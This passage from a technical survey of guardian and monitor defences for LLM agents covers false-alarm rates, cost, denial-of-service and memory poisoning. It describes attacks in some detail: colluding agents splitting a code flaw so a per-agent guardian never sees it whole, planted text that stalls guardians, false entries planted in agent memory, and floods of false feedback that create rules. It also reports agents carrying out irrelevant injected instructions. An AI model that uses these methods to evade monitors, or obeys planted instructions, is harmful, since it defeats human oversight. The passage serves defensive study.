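| Guardian, full history | 12% | 34% | 31 |

The history made no measurable difference. Both defences stopped most attacks by the compromised agent, because a single edit that adds unsafe code is suspicious even without context. Neither stopped collusion, where the rise from 30% to 34% is well within chance. The monitor and the guardian also performed almost identically in a browser test of harmful user requests, where attacks on agents running Qwen3-235B succeeded 36% of the time with no defence, 10% with the monitor and 9% with the guardian.

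More history might not help against collusion because the guardian keeps a separate log for each agent and never sees the two halves of the flaw together. A guardian that read both agents' logs, or inspected the combined code, would be a fairer test of whether history helps. Another possible reason is that the attack-specific instructions published for the two judges describe compromised agents but not collusion, so the judges may not have been told to look for it.

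The comparison used fixed attacks and didn't include instructions planted in documents, so it provides little evidence about indirect injection. AgentSentry's trend rule provides better evidence, because it uses a window of three tool returns and stopped most attempts at one slow attack. History is more likely to help when an attack unfolds over several steps by one agent.

### False alarms over a long task

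If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs, independently each time, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task with 20 outputs is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

Liu's measurements fit this formula fairly well on AgentDojo, where the harmless tasks averaged 3.5 outputs. ProtectAI's first detector flagged 3.5% of those outputs, so the formula predicts that it would interrupt about 11.7% of the tasks, and it interrupted 12.4%. The formula overestimated interruptions on τ-bench, predicting about 11% when the detector interrupted 6.8%, probably because its false alarms clustered in the same tasks. If the same detector flagged 3.5% of outputs in tasks with 20 outputs each, and the alarms didn't cluster, it would interrupt about half of the tasks.

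Extra checks make this worse if any one of them can stop the task. Three independent checks with 1% false alarms each would interrupt 45% of 20-output tasks. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for web agents, describes the alternative of flagging an input only when most detectors agree, which lowers both false alarms and detection. A majority vote of the same three checks would interrupt only about 0.6% of tasks. But if each check independently missed 10% of attacks, the vote would miss 2.8% of them, compared with 0.1% when any check can stop the task. Voting loses less detection when the checks share blind spots, since three checks that all miss the same 5% of attacks would miss about 5% under either rule.

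A false alarm does less harm if the agent can carry on after it. The monitor in *ORBIT* blocked at least one harmless action in 28% of harmless runs, but the agents tried another way, and the share of bugs they fixed fell only from 55.5% to 52.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the false blocks from 27 to 3 but raised ASR for the compromised agent from 12% to 30%, so letting agents retry was the better remedy here. Retrying also gives a hijacked agent more attempts, so the guardian has to check every retry, which AgentVisor doesn't do. And it doesn't solve the base-rate problem, because when attacks are rare, most alarms are false however the agent responds.

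### Cost, delay and denial of service

Shi and colleagues also measured resource use under three defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini. The figures are multiples of the undefended agent's use, and the token figures come from runs without attacks.

| Defence | Tokens | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Guard | 1.5× | 3.7× |
| Progent | 3.7× | 1.2× |
| DRIFT | 4.1× | 7.3× |

Progent used far more tokens than Tool-Guard but hardly slowed the agent down, so an operator should measure both token cost and delay.

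An attacker who can't take the user's money may still be able to stop the user's work by triggering the guardian's alarms. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated this attack on safeguards for language models, using their false positives to block legitimate requests. It should also work on a guardian that discards flagged documents, since someone who wants a bill to remain unpaid only has to get the invoice flagged. Repairing the text avoids some of this, and the guardian can tell the user which source caused the alarm so that one bad document doesn't end the whole task.

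The other way is to keep the guardian busy. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes planted text that makes a guardian reason at great length before it reaches a verdict. Texts developed on one open model made guardians based on eight other models use 13 to 63 times as many tokens. When several agents shared one guardian, a slow check for one agent also delayed the others.

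An operator can set a time limit, but then has to decide what happens when the guardian exceeds it. Zhou and colleagues tested both choices on ten shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds:

- **Allow the action.** The agent completed six tasks, compared with five when there was no attack. In one of the six, it submitted a payment that nothing had reviewed.
- **Block the action.** The guardian timed out on 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed only three tasks.

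Ten tasks are too few to show a real difference between five successes and six, but the dilemma doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It also applies to OpenAI's guardrail library, which by default lets the run continue if a check crashes.

Zhou and colleagues found no complete remedy. Filters missed the planted text, and stronger guardian models sometimes reasoned even longer. A guardian trained to give brief verdicts was harder to stall. The mechanism suggests two partial remedies that the study didn't test. The response to a timeout could depend on the action, so that the agent goes ahead with reading a page but waits for the user before making a payment. A guardian that receives no web content, such as Chrome's critic, also gives the attacker much less opportunity to plant anything that slows it down.

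### A guardian that remembers its mistakes

Some guardians store past decisions and use them to make later ones. When AegisAgent saves a wrong repair as a success, that repair becomes an example for similar cases, and the guardian can repeat the error without any further attack. A loop that never checks its repairs is especially prone to this, because it has little basis for recording them as successes.

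The measurements so far concern the memory of the agents that do the work. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested two agents that save information from the documents and web pages they read. On average, 50.5% of attacks got the attacker's content into long-term memory. A single success can do lasting harm because the agent later retrieves the entry as its own knowledge, in sessions that contain no planted text. Agents that wrote to and consulted their memory more readily were easier to attack.

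Dash and colleagues also found that defences against prompt injection only partly cover these attacks. Some planted entries contained no instruction, only a false fact or a made-up record of a past success, and looked like ordinary content. Agents typically stored what they decided to remember without any check. A guardian with the same kind of memory should have the same weakness, though that is an inference.

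Cleaning the memory afterwards is difficult. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested a defence on agents that work with health records. The defence gives each memory entry a trust score and removes entries that score below a threshold. A strict threshold could reject every entry, while a lenient one missed subtle attacks.

A guardian can instead limit how much it relies on each memory. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a guardian that learns from mistakes its users report. LiSA turns the reports into general rules about what to allow or refuse. It counts how many cases support or contradict each rule, starting with the reports that produced the rule and adding later feedback. Let *s* be the number that support it and *c* the number that contradict it. The rule's confidence is

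$$\text{Conf} = Q_\delta\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+c)\big)$$

Here Beta is the probability distribution of the rule's true accuracy given the evidence so far, and *Q_δ* is the value for which there is only a probability δ that the accuracy is lower. LiSA applies a rule only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. With δ = 5% and no cases against it, a rule has a confidence of only 0.22 after one supporting case and 0.76 after ten.

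This kept LiSA's results stable even when 20% of the users' reports had the wrong label, though the tests covered privacy decisions and harmful requests, not injections. The formula counts reports regardless of who sent them. It protects against occasional mistakes, but an attacker who could submit ten matching false reports would produce a rule that reaches LiSA's threshold. LiSA also keeps narrower rules for cases where similar reports disagree, and these don't have to reach the threshold.

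*SafeCoEvo* (2026), a system that improves an agent's safety instructions and its guardian together, takes a different precaution. Its prompt instructs the model that writes memories not to treat a failed task or a guardian's verdict as correct by default. The model has to compare the verdict with outside feedback, the original request and what the tools did. The rule is sensible, but it depends on feedback from somewhere other than the guardian, and an operator won't have any for an injection that nobody noticed.

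Retraining a guardian on new attacks raises the same problem. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes two systems that improved on their own benchmarks this way, but it treats the safety of the new training examples as unresolved. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the danger grows with time. As an agent acts on poisoned memories, its normal behaviour shifts towards them, so those memories stop looking unusual and a fixed threshold for rejecting them no longer fits. If that is right, an operator should keep an untouched copy of the original guardian and regularly compare it with the retrained one on the same cases.

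### Instructions the agent needs

A guardian can also fail by treating a useful instruction as an attack. The benchmark in *No More, No Less* (Mavali et al., May 2026) measures this by placing a detail the agent needs next to an irrelevant instruction.

The score has two parts. *U* is how often the agent completes the task after seeing the necessary detail, counting only tasks that it can solve with full instructions. *R* is how often it ignores the irrelevant instruction after seeing it. Task alignment is their product:

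$$T = U \times R$$

An agent that obeys everything has an *R* of 0, and one that ignores everything has a *U* of 0, so both score 0. The table shows five of the study's ten models. The first column of figures is the share of the original tasks, with full instructions, that each model completed.

| Model | Original tasks | *U* | *R* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
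| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

Skill at the tasks did not predict alignment. Most models used the necessary detail reasonably well but also carried out the irrelevant instruction. This mistake is easy to overlook because the agent usually still finishes the user's work.

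Irrelevant instructions were harder to ignore when they resembled the work at hand. MiniMax M2.7 ignored 88% of those written without knowledge of the task, 68% of those that suited the files around them and 50% of those that suited the task itself. Similarly, injections close to the user's task got past AttriGuard. The necessary detail also seems to make whatever is beside it more credible. When Mavali and colleagues removed that detail, the two models they tested carried out the irrelevant instruction 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

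They then tried six defences on three models. Two, Spotlighting and RUP, only add markers or reminders around tool outputs. The other four (SIC, PromptArmor, Task Shield and Firewall) use a language model to detect, rewrite or judge the content. With all six, agents followed fewer irrelevant instructions but also completed fewer tasks. Spotlighting and RUP caused the smallest reductions in both, while SIC left agents almost unable to complete the tasks.

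Task Shield stopped most irrelevant instructions with little loss in completed tasks when it used GPT-5.4 mini, but not when it used MiniMax M2.7 or Qwen-3.6. Task Shield asks the protected model to judge what is relevant, yet GPT-5.4 mini is the worst of the three at ignoring irrelevant instructions while it works, with an *R* of only 24%. Apparently a model can be poor at ignoring an instruction during a task but good at judging the same instruction when asked about it separately. An operator choosing a model for a guardian should therefore test it as a judge, on files that contain both relevant and irrelevant instructions, rather than rely on how well it resists injections as an agent.
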